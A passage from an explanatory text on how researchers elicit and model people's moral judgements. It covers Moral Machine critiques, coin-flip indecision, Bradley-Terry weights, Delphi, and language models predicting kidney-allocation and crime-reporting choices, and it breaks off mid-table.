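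When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. The first figure is high partly because the question mentioned only gender, so even a very slight preference could decide the answer. The preference for women was among the weaker ones in the Moral Machine, where the crash scenarios combined several factors.

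Bigman and Gray anticipated the objection that people liked the third option because it didn't mention killing, so in a second study, of 843 Americans, they reworded the option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most participants still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law. In a third study, of 993 participants, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only matters such as the number of lives over one that also considered age, gender and status.

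The Moral Machine's researchers answered in the same issue of *Nature*. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided on other grounds. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. This is true of the average effect, but it doesn't help identify the people who believe in equality. Someone who always lets the car go straight on because everyone's life counts the same gives the same answers as someone who objects to swerving.

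Their complaint about wording is stronger. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car kills children and elderly people "indiscriminately", which sounds much worse than treating their lives equally. They also note that Bigman and Gray's own rewording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

They then produced unpublished data. After their 13 crashes, visitors could set a slider for each factor, with a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, for example, and could choose equality by placing it in the middle. The results cover 585,531 people:

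| Feature | Choices in crashes | Answers to Bigman and Gray with equality on offer | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Strongly favour more | Equality not the most common answer | Favour more |
| Age | Favour the young, by 0.49 | About 80% equality | Favour the young |
| Obeying the law | Favour the lawful | 53.1% favour the lawful (reworded) | Favour the lawful |
| Status | Favour higher status | 84.7% equality (reworded) | Mostly equality |
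| Fitness | Weakly favour the fit | 88.8% equality (reworded) | Mostly equality |
| Gender | Weakly favour women | 97.9% equality; 92.6% reworded | Mostly equality |

The two sides agree more than the exchange suggests. On status, fitness and gender, equal treatment was the most common answer whenever people could choose it. Awad and his co-authors accept that visitors' crash choices about status may reflect a bias they would not want a car to act on. So the forced choices are poor evidence of the norms people hold about these three features.

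People's views on age are harder to determine. The slider results support the crash results, but each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices in the crashes. The pattern was the same among visitors who moved the relevant slider, though the starting point may still have affected where they stopped. The 80% figure for equality comes from the version of the question that mentioned killing only in the other two options. A fair test would describe all the options in equally grim terms and start every slider in the middle.

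### Declining to choose

People can also refuse to choose in a particular case. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed two groups 15 pairs of kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient from each pair. The 62 in the other could ask for a coin flip instead, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers (30%).

Researchers often assume that people are undecided only when the options seem about equally good. If so, people forced to choose should split their would-be coin flips evenly. For each pair, McElfresh and his co-authors compared votes for the more popular patient with votes for the other one:

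| | More popular patient | Other patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | none |

In the first group, the more popular patient would get 77% of the votes if the coin flips were split evenly and 89% if they were ignored. The group that had to choose gave that patient 83%, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient without that option. Many of those who asked for a coin flip apparently leaned one way but didn't think that preference should decide who got a kidney.

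In one example, two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. Participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less when forced to choose, but most flipped a coin when they had that option. A model trained on the forced answers would learn to penalise a fourth drink, even though most participants would have left the decision to chance.

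People may choose to flip a coin for several reasons. The patients may seem too alike, both may seem so deserving that turning either away is painful, or each may be better in some respect. In a larger survey of 132 people who could flip a coin, no single explanation fitted everyone. Some people may also think chance is the fair way to decide, which is itself a moral norm, or may not want the responsibility. An "undecided" button records all of these as the same answer, so a short follow-up question about the reason would help.

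### Choosing the features

Participants can weigh only what the researcher shows them. The Moral Machine's designers put homeless people and criminals in a group of low "social value", and doctors, executives and pregnant women in a high one. They said that these labels reflected common perceptions and that they did not endorse them. Their main analysis of status compared only executives with homeless people. Even so, visitors had to choose between people on a scale they had not helped create. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had also made visitors choose between Black and white people. The combined choices might have revealed a racial bias, but they would hardly have shown that people wanted cars to act on it.

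Including a feature may also suggest to participants that it matters. Someone who would never have asked about a patient's drinking may base their choice on it because it is listed on the card and little else separates the two patients. One precaution is to ask people, before they see any cases, what they would want to know.

Leaving a feature out causes a different problem, because people may guess at what is missing. Hainmueller and his co-authors suggest that when a survey gives an immigrant's country of origin but not their education, apparent views about the country may be views about education. Similarly, if a kidney survey gives patients' ages but not how long each would live after the transplant, participants may assume that younger patients would live longer. They might then seem to care about youth when they actually care about how much good the kidney would do.

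The Moral Machine left out uncertainty and personal ties. Participants knew every character's age and fate for sure, which Awad and his co-authors call unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. A real car would more often have to weigh a small risk to one person against a larger risk to another, and people's preferences about deaths that are sure to happen don't settle how to do that. The characters were also strangers. The researchers' earlier work had found that a personal relationship to the victims made little difference, but that finding came only from Americans judging car crashes.

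Adding every feature that might matter also causes problems. Each one gives participants more to read, and the survey needs more questions to estimate its effect.

### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

Active learning is meant to reduce the number of questions by choosing each one based on the answers so far. Suppose a participant has repeatedly chosen younger patients over older ones and patients who have waited longer over those who have waited less. More questions of that kind would add little information, so a more useful question would offer a choice between a young patient who has just joined the waiting list and an old one who has waited for years.

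The program shows a pair, records the answer, updates its model of the participant and looks for the most informative pair to show next. Keswani and colleagues tested two ways of choosing that pair. One picks the pair for which the current model predicts the answer with the least confidence. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks many models that could explain the answers and looks for a pair on which those models make confident but conflicting predictions.

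Both methods assume that the participant's preferences stay the same during the survey and aren't affected by the order of the questions, that the program uses the right kind of model, and that the answers contain little random variation. Keswani and his co-authors broke each assumption in turn with simulated participants and compared active learning with questions chosen at random.

With five features, when a simulated participant switched early to caring about only their most important one, the Bayesian method overtook random questions again within about ten comparisons. With ten features and a switch after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the survey. They had been choosing questions to refine an estimate of preferences the participant no longer held. Real people may well change like this, since many form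 a view on an unfamiliar problem only by working through cases.

Active learning also lost most of its benefit when the model did not match how participants made decisions. Most of these programs add up a score from each feature, but a person might follow a rule such as "give priority to anyone under 50" and ignore exact ages. When simulated participants used rules like this and there were few features, active learning did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. Features missing from the survey lowered accuracy for every method, and active learning's advantage shrank as more features were missing.

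Random variation in answers did less damage than one might expect, given that active learning selects close calls, where people are least consistent. The Bayesian method still beat random questions when simulated participants had fixed weights and only made mistakes when comparing the totals. It lost its advantage when the weights themselves varied substantially from one question to the next. These results all come from simulations, so they show what would go wrong if people behaved this way, but not how often people do.

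Active learning also complicates calculating an average like the Moral Machine's, which relies on assigning cases to participants at random. When a participant's answers determine the next question, people with different views see different cases, so a simple comparison of averages can mislead. Researchers can avoid this by including some randomly chosen questions, which also provide a fair test of the finished model.

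### A checklist of design faults

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Earlier cases influence later answers | Results from the first question differ from results from later ones |
| Position influences the choice | A feature's effect changes when the options swap sides |
| Two features always vary together | No case shows one without the other, so the data can't separate their effects |
| The survey forces a choice | Many people choose equality or a coin flip once they can |
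| The wording favours one option | An equally accurate rewording shifts the answers |
| An important feature is missing | Participants ask about it, or another feature's effect shrinks when the researcher adds it |
| The mix of cases produces the result | The effect changes a lot when the researcher reweights the same answers |
| Active learning has gone astray | The model predicts answers to fresh random cases no better than one trained on random questions |

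## Fitting a model to one person's judgements

Suppose Maria has looked at several dozen pairs of kidney patients and said which patient in each pair should get the kidney. A researcher wants a formula that takes the features of any two patients, including ones she has never seen, and predicts her choice. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

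### The Bradley-Terry model

The original model gives each option a score and makes the option with the higher score the likelier choice. To cover new patients, researchers build the score out of features. They multiply each feature by a weight, a number that shows how strongly it sways the person, and add up the results. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, write the model for kidney patients in this form:

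ln [*P*(A) / *P*(B)] = Σ *w* × (*a* − *b*)

Here *P*(A) is the probability that Maria chooses patient A, *a* and *b* are the two patients' values for a feature, *w* is the weight of that feature, and the sum (Σ) runs over all the features. The fraction on the left is the odds that she chooses A, which are 3 to 1 if she would choose A three times out of four. The natural logarithm (ln) puts the odds on a scale where zero means she is equally likely to choose either patient, a positive number means she is more likely to choose A, and a negative number means she is more likely to choose B.

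Suppose Maria's weights are 0.8 for every ten years of life gained and 0.5 for every dependent child:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 10 | +10 | 0.8 per ten years | +0.8 |
| Dependent children | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.5 per child | −1.0 |
| Total | | | | | −0.2 |

The log-odds are −0.2, so the probability that she chooses A is 1 / (1 + *e*^0.2), or 0.45. She leans slightly towards B.

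The weights also give an exchange rate between years and children. Ten years count for 0.8, so one year counts for 0.08. A child counts for 0.5, as much as 0.5 / 0.08 = 6.25 years. If B had one child instead of two, Maria would lean towards A.

The exchange rate depends only on the ratio of the weights. Suppose Tom's weights are 1.6 and 1.0, exactly twice Maria's. He also treats a child as equal to 6.25 years, but his log-odds for the same pair are −0.4, so he chooses A with probability 0.40. With weights ten times Maria's, the probability would fall to 0.12. The overall size of the weights therefore measures how reliably a person picks the patient with the higher score. A researcher who saw only that Tom's weight for children was double Maria's might wrongly conclude that he cared more about children.

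The probabilities are just as easy to misread. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it doesn't follow that they value the young patient nine times as much. Someone could choose the younger patient with probability 1 even when the difference in age was tiny.

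Maria's 0.45 could mean that she would choose A in 45 of 100 repetitions, or that she has a settled preference which the researcher can't yet identify. The same mathematics covers both cases. It adds random noise to each patient's score, and the noise can represent either Maria's wavering or what the researcher doesn't know. One type of noise gives the Bradley-Terry model. Noise that follows a bell curve gives the closely related Thurstone-Mosteller model, which Noothigattu and his co-authors used. They interpreted its probabilities as their own confidence about what each voter prefers.

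### Estimating the weights

Nobody can see Maria's weights, so the researcher has to work back from her answers. The standard method, logistic regression, looks for the weights that make the answers she actually gave as probable as possible. Here are three of her answers, with the probability that two different sets of weights give to each:

| Pair | Maria's choice | Weights 0.8 and 0.5 | Weights 0.5 and 0.8 |
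|---|---|---|---|
| A gains 10 more years, B has two more children | B | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| A gains 20 more years, B has one more child | A | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| A gains 10 more years, B has one more child | A | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| All three answers (multiplied together) | | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The first set of weights fits better. A computer repeats the comparison for other weights until it can't improve the fit.

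Taken at face value, Maria's first answer shows that one child counts for more than five years, and her third shows that one child counts for less than ten. Any exchange rate in between fits. Because her three answers are perfectly consistent, the computer can always improve the fit by making the weights larger. With weights of 15 and 10, the probability of all three answers rises to 0.99. The model would then predict that Maria hardly ever wavers, based on only three answers. Researchers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for large weights.

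Noothigattu and his co-authors suggest asking each person for a few dozen comparisons. Keswani, Cousins and their colleagues showed participants 60 in each session and fitted eight weights to the answers. That is enough for a rough picture. Suppose each patient in Maria's survey is randomly given zero, one or two children and a gain of ten, twenty or thirty years. By a rough calculation, 60 answers would estimate her weight of 0.5 per child with a margin of error of about 0.5 either way, so the researcher could barely rule out that patients' children make no difference to her judgements. With 330 answers, the margin would shrink to about 0.2.

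### Borrowing from other people

Few people will answer 330 questions about kidneys. A Moral Machine session had only 13 crashes, and *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) tried to learn each visitor's weights from eight of them. It used a hierarchical model, which assumes that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, vary around a group average. The program estimates the average, how much people vary around it and each person's weights together.

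In the simplest case, the estimate for one person is a compromise between the group's average weight *g* and the weight *o* that the person's own answers suggest:

estimate = (*g*/*t*² + *o*/*s*²) / (1/*t*² + 1/*s*²)

Here *t* is how much people in the group typically differ from the average, and *s* is the typical error in an estimate from the person's own answers. The more answers a person gives, the smaller *s* becomes and the more their own answers count. Suppose the group's average weight for a child is 0.5, people typically differ from it by 0.3, and Priya's own answers suggest 1.5:

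| Priya's answers | Typical error (*s*) | Estimate of her weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 1.09 |
| 330 | 0.11 | 1.38 |

Kim and his co-authors also got more information from each answer by breaking the Moral Machine's characters into shared features. A female doctor counts as female and as a doctor, so a choice about her is also evidence of how the visitor sees other women and other doctors. The program also learns which weights tend to occur together. If people who favour infants also tend to favour pregnant women, a visitor's choices about one help to predict choices about the other.

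Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model by fitting it to the first eight decisions of between 4 and 128 visitors and predicting each visitor's remaining five. Its predictions improved as they added visitors, and were better than those of a model that gave everybody the same weights. A model that treated each visitor separately did not improve with more visitors. They then checked the hierarchical model against response times, which they hadn't used to fit it. In 22,451 judgements by 1,727 visitors from the United States, people took longer over crashes where the model's prediction was close to even. This suggests that the scores reflect something about how hard people find a choice.

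If Priya really does give children three times as much weight as her neighbours do, a hierarchical model will still estimate after eight answers that her weighting is nearly average. Such compromises between a person's answers and the group average reduce error across the whole group. But an ethics bot is supposed to serve people whose values differ from the community's, and the model's estimates are least accurate for them until it has enough of their answers.

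### Weights or rules

The model so far is linear, so every extra child adds the same amount to the score and no feature changes the importance of another. People don't always decide like this. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which some participants cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many.

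A decision rule can capture such habits. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, simulated a decision-maker who looks at dependents first and gives the kidney to the patient who has any. Ties go to the patient who would gain more years, then to the one who has waited longer, and any remaining tie is broken at random. In Maria's example, this rule always picks B. It would still pick B if A gained 40 years instead of 20, whereas Maria's weights would then give A a 0.80 probability of being chosen.

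The difference may not show up in a survey. Suppose all the patients gain between 10 and 30 years, and a model gives a weight of 3 to having any dependents and 1 to every ten years. The gains of two patients differ by at most 20 years, which is worth 2, so the model always favours a patient with dependents over one without, as the rule does. But the weights imply that a large enough gain in years would change the person's mind, while the rule implies that no gain would. To find out which is right, the researcher would have to offer a larger gain than any in the survey.

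Cousins and colleagues developed a compromise between weights and rules. Their model learns a separate score for each value of a feature, so having no children might score 0, having one child 1.0 and having two 1.1. The scores for one feature can also depend on the value of another. The model then adds up the scores and compares the totals, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

They compared this model with several others on one person at a time, including decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions that a program learns from the answers) and neural networks. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, which lets it learn complicated patterns but makes it hard to see why it gave an answer. The 15 people in the first study had given about 383 usable answers each, and the 40 in the second about 330. There were also five simulated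 decision-makers who used rules such as the one about dependents. Each model learned from 70% of a person's answers and predicted the rest:

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Separate scores for each value | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The neural network was no better than the linear model at predicting real people's judgements. The comparison slightly favoured the linear model, because it received the differences between the two patients, while the tree and the network received each patient's features and had to learn that swapping the patients should reverse the answer. Even so, with this number of answers, someone who wanted a readable model could use the linear one without losing accuracy.

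Two models can predict a person's judgements about equally well and still describe that person differently. For P4, a participant in the first study, the linear model was right 76% of the time and the model with separate scores 78%. Chance differences between test sets could produce a larger gap. Both models show that P4 cared most about dependents and drinking and hardly at all about past crimes. According to the linear model, P4 also cared somewhat about years of life. The other model suggests that P4 considered years of life only for patients with no dependents, and saw a much bigger difference between having no dependents and having one than between having one and having two.

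The second description may be wrong, even though it sounds more like a person thinking. The best evidence for it comes from the simulated decision-makers, whose rules are known. One of them gave a point for having any dependents and another for having waited more than six years, and the new model recovered both cut-offs. A researcher could test the description directly by showing P4 more pairs in which both patients have dependents and only the years of life differ.

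### More data, more complicated models

Flexible models such as neural networks need a lot of data, and pooling everyone's answers provides more of it. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) used similar kidney surveys of 30 and 80 people to compare three flexible models fitted to each person separately with the same models fitted to everyone together. Two of the models combine many decision trees. A random forest uses the majority prediction of its trees, while XGBoost adds each new tree to correct the errors of earlier ones.

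| Model | 30 people, separately | 30 people, pooled | 80 people, separately | 80 people, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 91.9% | 91.5% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Random forest | 91.5% | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Neural network | 91.7% | 90.1% | 88.8% | 87.0% |

The paper concludes that models fitted to one person's answers consistently do better than models fitted to pooled answers, but in the larger survey XGBoost did better with pooled answers. The differences are small, which is surprising if people disagree about who should get a kidney. One explanation is that in many of the randomly generated pairs, almost everybody would choose the same patient. Another is that the inputs for the smaller survey included the participant's city, time zone and response time, which may have helped the pooled model tell participants apart. Those inputs also make the models poor descriptions of anyone's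 moral views, because a participant's time zone is not a reason to choose one patient over another.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, pooled about 12.5 million decisions from the Moral Machine in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. A linear model with a weight for each type of character predicted 73.2% of new decisions. Adding penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally raised this to 76.3%, and a neural network reached 77.4%. The network outperformed the linear models only when trained on more than 100,000 decisions, which is more than any one person will ever make.

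But a network trained on a crowd can show what a simpler model is missing. When a car was heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and could swerve into a cat crossing legally, 78% of visitors saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the linear model predicted only 41% because its penalties for swerving and for breaking the law together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Agrawal and colleagues then added six features for the type of choice, such as humans against animals or old against young. This raised the linear model's accuracy to 77.1% and closed most of its gap with the network.

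Comparing the linear model with the network, rather than directly with the data, helps to avoid fitting noise. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths explain in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) that in a large dataset the linear model's worst errors are often just noise. In one crash, more than 99% of 649 participants appeared to have saved a dog and three cats and killed four people. The linear model and the network both predicted the opposite, which suggests that the data were wrong. Changing the linear model to fit that crash would have made the model worse. The researchers concentrated on cases that the network could predict and the linear model couldn't, and found three further patterns, which they confirmed in new experiments. One was that people favour humans over animals much less when the humans are criminals.

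This suggests that researchers modelling one person's judgements can use the crowd's answers to find out which features and combinations might matter, and the person's own answers to find out how much each matters to that person.

Another approach is to make the network small enough to inspect. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of network used in chatbots, on pooled Moral Machine decisions. It has about 104,000 adjustable numbers and correctly predicted 77.1% of decisions about crashes it hadn't seen. A larger version reached 77.5%, but they preferred the smaller one because it was easier to study.

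Goel and colleagues then measured how the presence of each character changed the network's probability of sparing a group. A pregnant woman raised it by 12 percentage points and a girl by 9, while an old woman lowered it by 6 and a criminal by 10. These figures are easy to read, but a linear model provides a similar list without this extra analysis. Its accuracy in the earlier study was also 77.1%, although the two studies used different selections of the data. Goel and colleagues had less success in finding where the network calculated the moral scores. They identified 45 units that seemed to compute them, but switching those units off lowered the network's agreement with the scores only from 92.1% to 90.8%, so most of the calculation must have happened elsewhere in the network.

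For one person with a few hundred answers, a linear model or one with separate scores for each value is a better choice than a neural network. A neural network is still worth fitting as a check. If it predicts the person's answers much better, the readable model probably leaves something out.

### What a weight leaves out

Kim and his co-authors call a person's weights "moral principles" and a group's average weights its "group norm". Those are strong terms for a set of numbers. Maria's weight of 0.5 shows that patients' children affect her judgement. But if this is because she feels for other parents, she may not give that as her reason, just as the man on the garden committee would not mention his brother.

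Even people who would give a reason may give different ones. Participants whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed counted years on the waiting list because they saw them as a sign of urgent need or a measure of suffering, or because they thought it fair to help whoever had waited longest. Three people with these different reasons could give waiting time exactly the same weight, but they would disagree about a patient who had waited nine years in fairly good health. The long wait would strengthen that patient's claim only for the person whose reason was fairness.

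Maria might also reject her own exchange rate if the researcher showed it to her. She has never thought of a child as worth 6.25 years of someone's life, and she might decide that she had been giving children too much weight. The model would still have predicted her earlier choices correctly, but she would no longer defend them.

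## Using language models to predict and put into words what people hold

Maria's Bradley-Terry model can compare only kidney patients, using only the features the researcher chose, and it can give her only a list of weights. A language model can take a case described in ordinary words. It can also answer in words, so it might be able to describe the standard Maria seems to follow.

Researchers use language models to predict what most people in a group would judge, to predict what one person would judge, and to write down a norm that the person would recognise as their own. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe prediction as estimating *P*(*j* | *q*, *π*), the probability that members of a population *π* give judgement *j* to question *q*. They contrast this with deriving a judgement from the principles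 of a moral theory by a valid argument, and point out that a model could do either without the other. Writing down a person's norm involves elements of both, because the norm has to lead to the judgements the person actually makes. The person also has to accept the norm, whatever philosophers think of it.

### Delphi

In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls proposed collecting many people's judgements of many cases and looking for the patterns behind them. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried this with a language model, Delphi, in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Delphi predicts what American survey workers would say about an everyday act. Although Oren Etzioni worked on it, Delphi is not an ethics bot, because it has no information about the person asking.

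The team started with UNICORN, a version of Google's language model T5 with 11 billion parameters and extra training on common-sense questions. Moral judgements often depend on common-sense knowledge. For example, people need to know about electricity to judge whether it is all right to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin. The team then trained the model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million examples they assembled from four existing collections of judgements. Given a description such as "helping a friend spread fake news", the resulting model, Delphi, classes the act as good, bad or up to the individual, and adds a short phrase such as "it's bad".

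The team's software generated some of the 1.7 million judgements. When a collection contained the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", for instance, the software also produced the reverse, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no". It also varied the punctuation and grammar so that Delphi could handle careless typing.

Delphi scored 92.8% on examples that were not in its training data, while GPT-4, given no examples, scored 79.5%. Some of that gap probably comes from Delphi's training on the task, because the older GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when given 30 examples. The scoring was also fairly lenient. Three survey workers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and the majority decided. Someone might find both "it's okay" and "it's rude" plausible as judgments of ignoring a friend's phone call, so a plausible answer need not be the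 one most people would give.

Delphi needed very little moral training to gain most of this skill. By a slightly different measure, it reached 86.9% after training on fewer than 2,000 judgements, a thousandth of the full set, and 93.2% after training on all of them. This suggests that much of its ability to predict moral judgements came from the text T5 had already been trained on.

A better test is whether Delphi's verdict changes when a relevant detail does. Its verdict on killing a bear is "it's wrong", on killing a bear to save a child "it's okay", and on killing a bear to please a child "it's wrong". The first paper on the system, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), gives similar examples, such as that skipping work to visit the hospital is okay but skipping it to visit a museum is irresponsible. The team wrote 259 cases with added details of this kind. Delphi's verdict always moved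 in the same direction as people's, and by the right amount 74.5% of the time.

The public found other weaknesses within days after the demonstration went online in October 2021. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, spending $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got it to produce racist and sexist statements and statements approving of genocide. The Allen Institute, which built Delphi, added a disclaimer and then terms that users had to accept.

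Jiang and colleagues later built a version that combines Delphi's predictions with rules. Given "mass genocide for the greater good", the program rephrases the description and splits it into parts. Delphi rates genocide as bad and achieving a greater good as good. The program adds verdicts from ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then marks which verdicts contradict one another and looks for the final answer that leaves the least conflict, which here is "bad". Accuracy rose by 3.7% on provocative cases from the public demonstration and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. A small fall is to be expected, because Gert's principles were included because they seem right, and following them will sometimes give a different answer from the survey workers'.

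### The case against Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, examined the 2021 version of Delphi and concluded that any such system is "unsafe at any accuracy". Some of their complaints are about the data. Delphi's output was "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. Its output was "you shouldn't" both for Mormons drinking coffee and for pregnant women drinking coffee, although the first is a matter of religious law and the second of health. Short descriptions can also be ambiguous, as with "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", where the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has.

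These faults matter for AI-assisted ethics even if nobody takes Delphi's advice, because a program that mixes up prudence, religion and morals gives a muddled account of the moral norms people hold. Jiang and colleagues defend the broad collection by citing psychologists who doubt that anyone can clearly separate moral norms from social conventions. That is a fair defense of including examples like talking loudly in a library, but it doesn't justify including the soy milk example.

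Talat and colleagues' main objection is that Delphi cannot be merely descriptive, as its makers said it was, because calling an act wrong means saying how people ought to behave. They compare Delphi with the contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was nearly right. The ox had an actual weight for the guesses to converge on, but the average opinion about the Roma in much of Europe is hostile, and it isn't right just because it is average.

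The 2025 paper maintains that Delphi predicts judgements and does not lay down moral truth. It adds that releasing the Norm Bank does not endorse the judgements in it, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. This seems right about the data but less convincing about the answers. A pollster can report that 80% of people find something rude without calling it rude, but Delphi answers "it's rude", with no mention of who thinks so or how many disagree. Even Talat and colleagues accept that such a model could at best resemble a poll of the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. If Delphi gave its answers in that form ("about four in five American survey workers would call this rude"), the objection would be much weaker and users would learn more.

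### Crashes and kidneys

Later studies ask how well general-purpose models, without Delphi's special training, match people's judgements. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put up to 10,000 Moral Machine crashes to each of 75 models or versions of models. The smallest had 0.27 billion adjustable numbers and the largest about 1,000 billion. For each model, Takemoto calculated the nine effects that the original study had calculated for people, such as the 0.49 for age, and combined the differences into one distance:

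*D* = √ Σ (*m* − *h*)²

Here *m* is the model's effect for a factor, *h* is the human effect, and the sum runs over the nine factors. If a model had an effect of 0.69 for age and matched people on the other eight factors, *D* would be 0.20.

Larger models were closer to people. *D* was proportional to *S*^−0.10, where *S* is the model's size, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model a thousand times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among small models. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size and type, but nearly all the models came out in 2024 and 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

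A small *D* means that a model reproduces the worldwide averages, but very different populations can produce the same average. *D* also does not show which way a model errs, so a model that favoured the young too strongly could have the same score as one that favoured them too weakly.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several language models the same pairs of kidney patients that earlier researchers had shown to people. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all well behind the best models of late 2026. When one patient was better placed on every feature, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. In contested cases, most models often favoured the patient most people had not chosen. The models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work, while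 people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity.

In another comparison, 289 people and 30 runs of each model judged every pairing of eight patients. The patients were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age first but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank often and had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the one who drank less.

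Each model's answers also varied much less than people's, so asking one model many times is no substitute for asking many people. Across 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority. When Dickerson and colleagues put the same pairs to each model 60 times, between 0.2% and 6.2% of its answers differed from its usual choice. They also gave the models the option of a coin flip. People chose this in 30% of answers in McElfresh's study, but the models hardly ever did, even after the researchers reworded the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

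Training language models on people's answers helps them predict further answers. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 answers, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more answers from each person. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as that of a simple decision tree trained on the same answers. The trained models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had wanted a coin flip.

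### Three questions with different answers

A model's answer also depends on which question the researcher asks. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes someone who witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes are assault, fraud and burglary, each at four levels of seriousness. Six models answered 1,296 questions about these situations, three times each:

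| Question | Share of answers in favour of reporting the crime |
|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | Above 0.9 |
| Do people report it? | About 0.5 |
| Do you report it? | Above 0.9 |

In one case, the witness's best friend had committed a break-in. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report the friend, because burglary is a serious crime and personal ties shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. But it predicted that people would not report the friend, because of loyalty and the pain of betrayal. Across the models, how close the witness was to the offender strongly affected predictions of what people would do but had little effect on answers about what was right.

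All three answers could be reasonable, since people often fail to do what they think is right. The danger is using one answer as if it were another. "Do people report it?" is about a descriptive norm, and "do you?" is about the model's own norms, loosely speaking. The answer to "is it right?" is also the model's own verdict, but a researcher studying norms wants to know how many people would call it right. Many people may think that loyalty to a brother is a good reason to keep quiet, and see no weakness in it. A researcher who relied on the models' answers to "is it right?" would miss these people.

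The study provides little evidence about which answer is closest to people's views. To check the predictions of behaviour, four annotators reviewed 80 of the cases, but they said whether each crime should be reported, not whether people do report it.

Delphi's answers also depend on whether a statement describes how the world is or how it should be. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and its answers disagreed with 1.3% of them. When they changed "have" to "should have", the share fell to 0.2%. Some of the answers that looked prejudiced therefore seem to have been descriptions of how the world is. A question for a language model should name the people and the kind of judgement, such as "What share of American adults would say that it is right to report a brother for this?"

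### Predicting one person

A personal adviser needs to know what its user would say, which may not be what most people would say. One idea is to show a language model some of the person's past judgements and ask it to continue in the same way. Dickerson and colleagues tried this with the same 132 people. They gave each model 20 of a person's choices between kidney patients and asked it to predict the other 20. For comparison, they fitted a decision tree and a small neural network to the same 20 choices:

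| Model | Correct without the person's choices | Correct with 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
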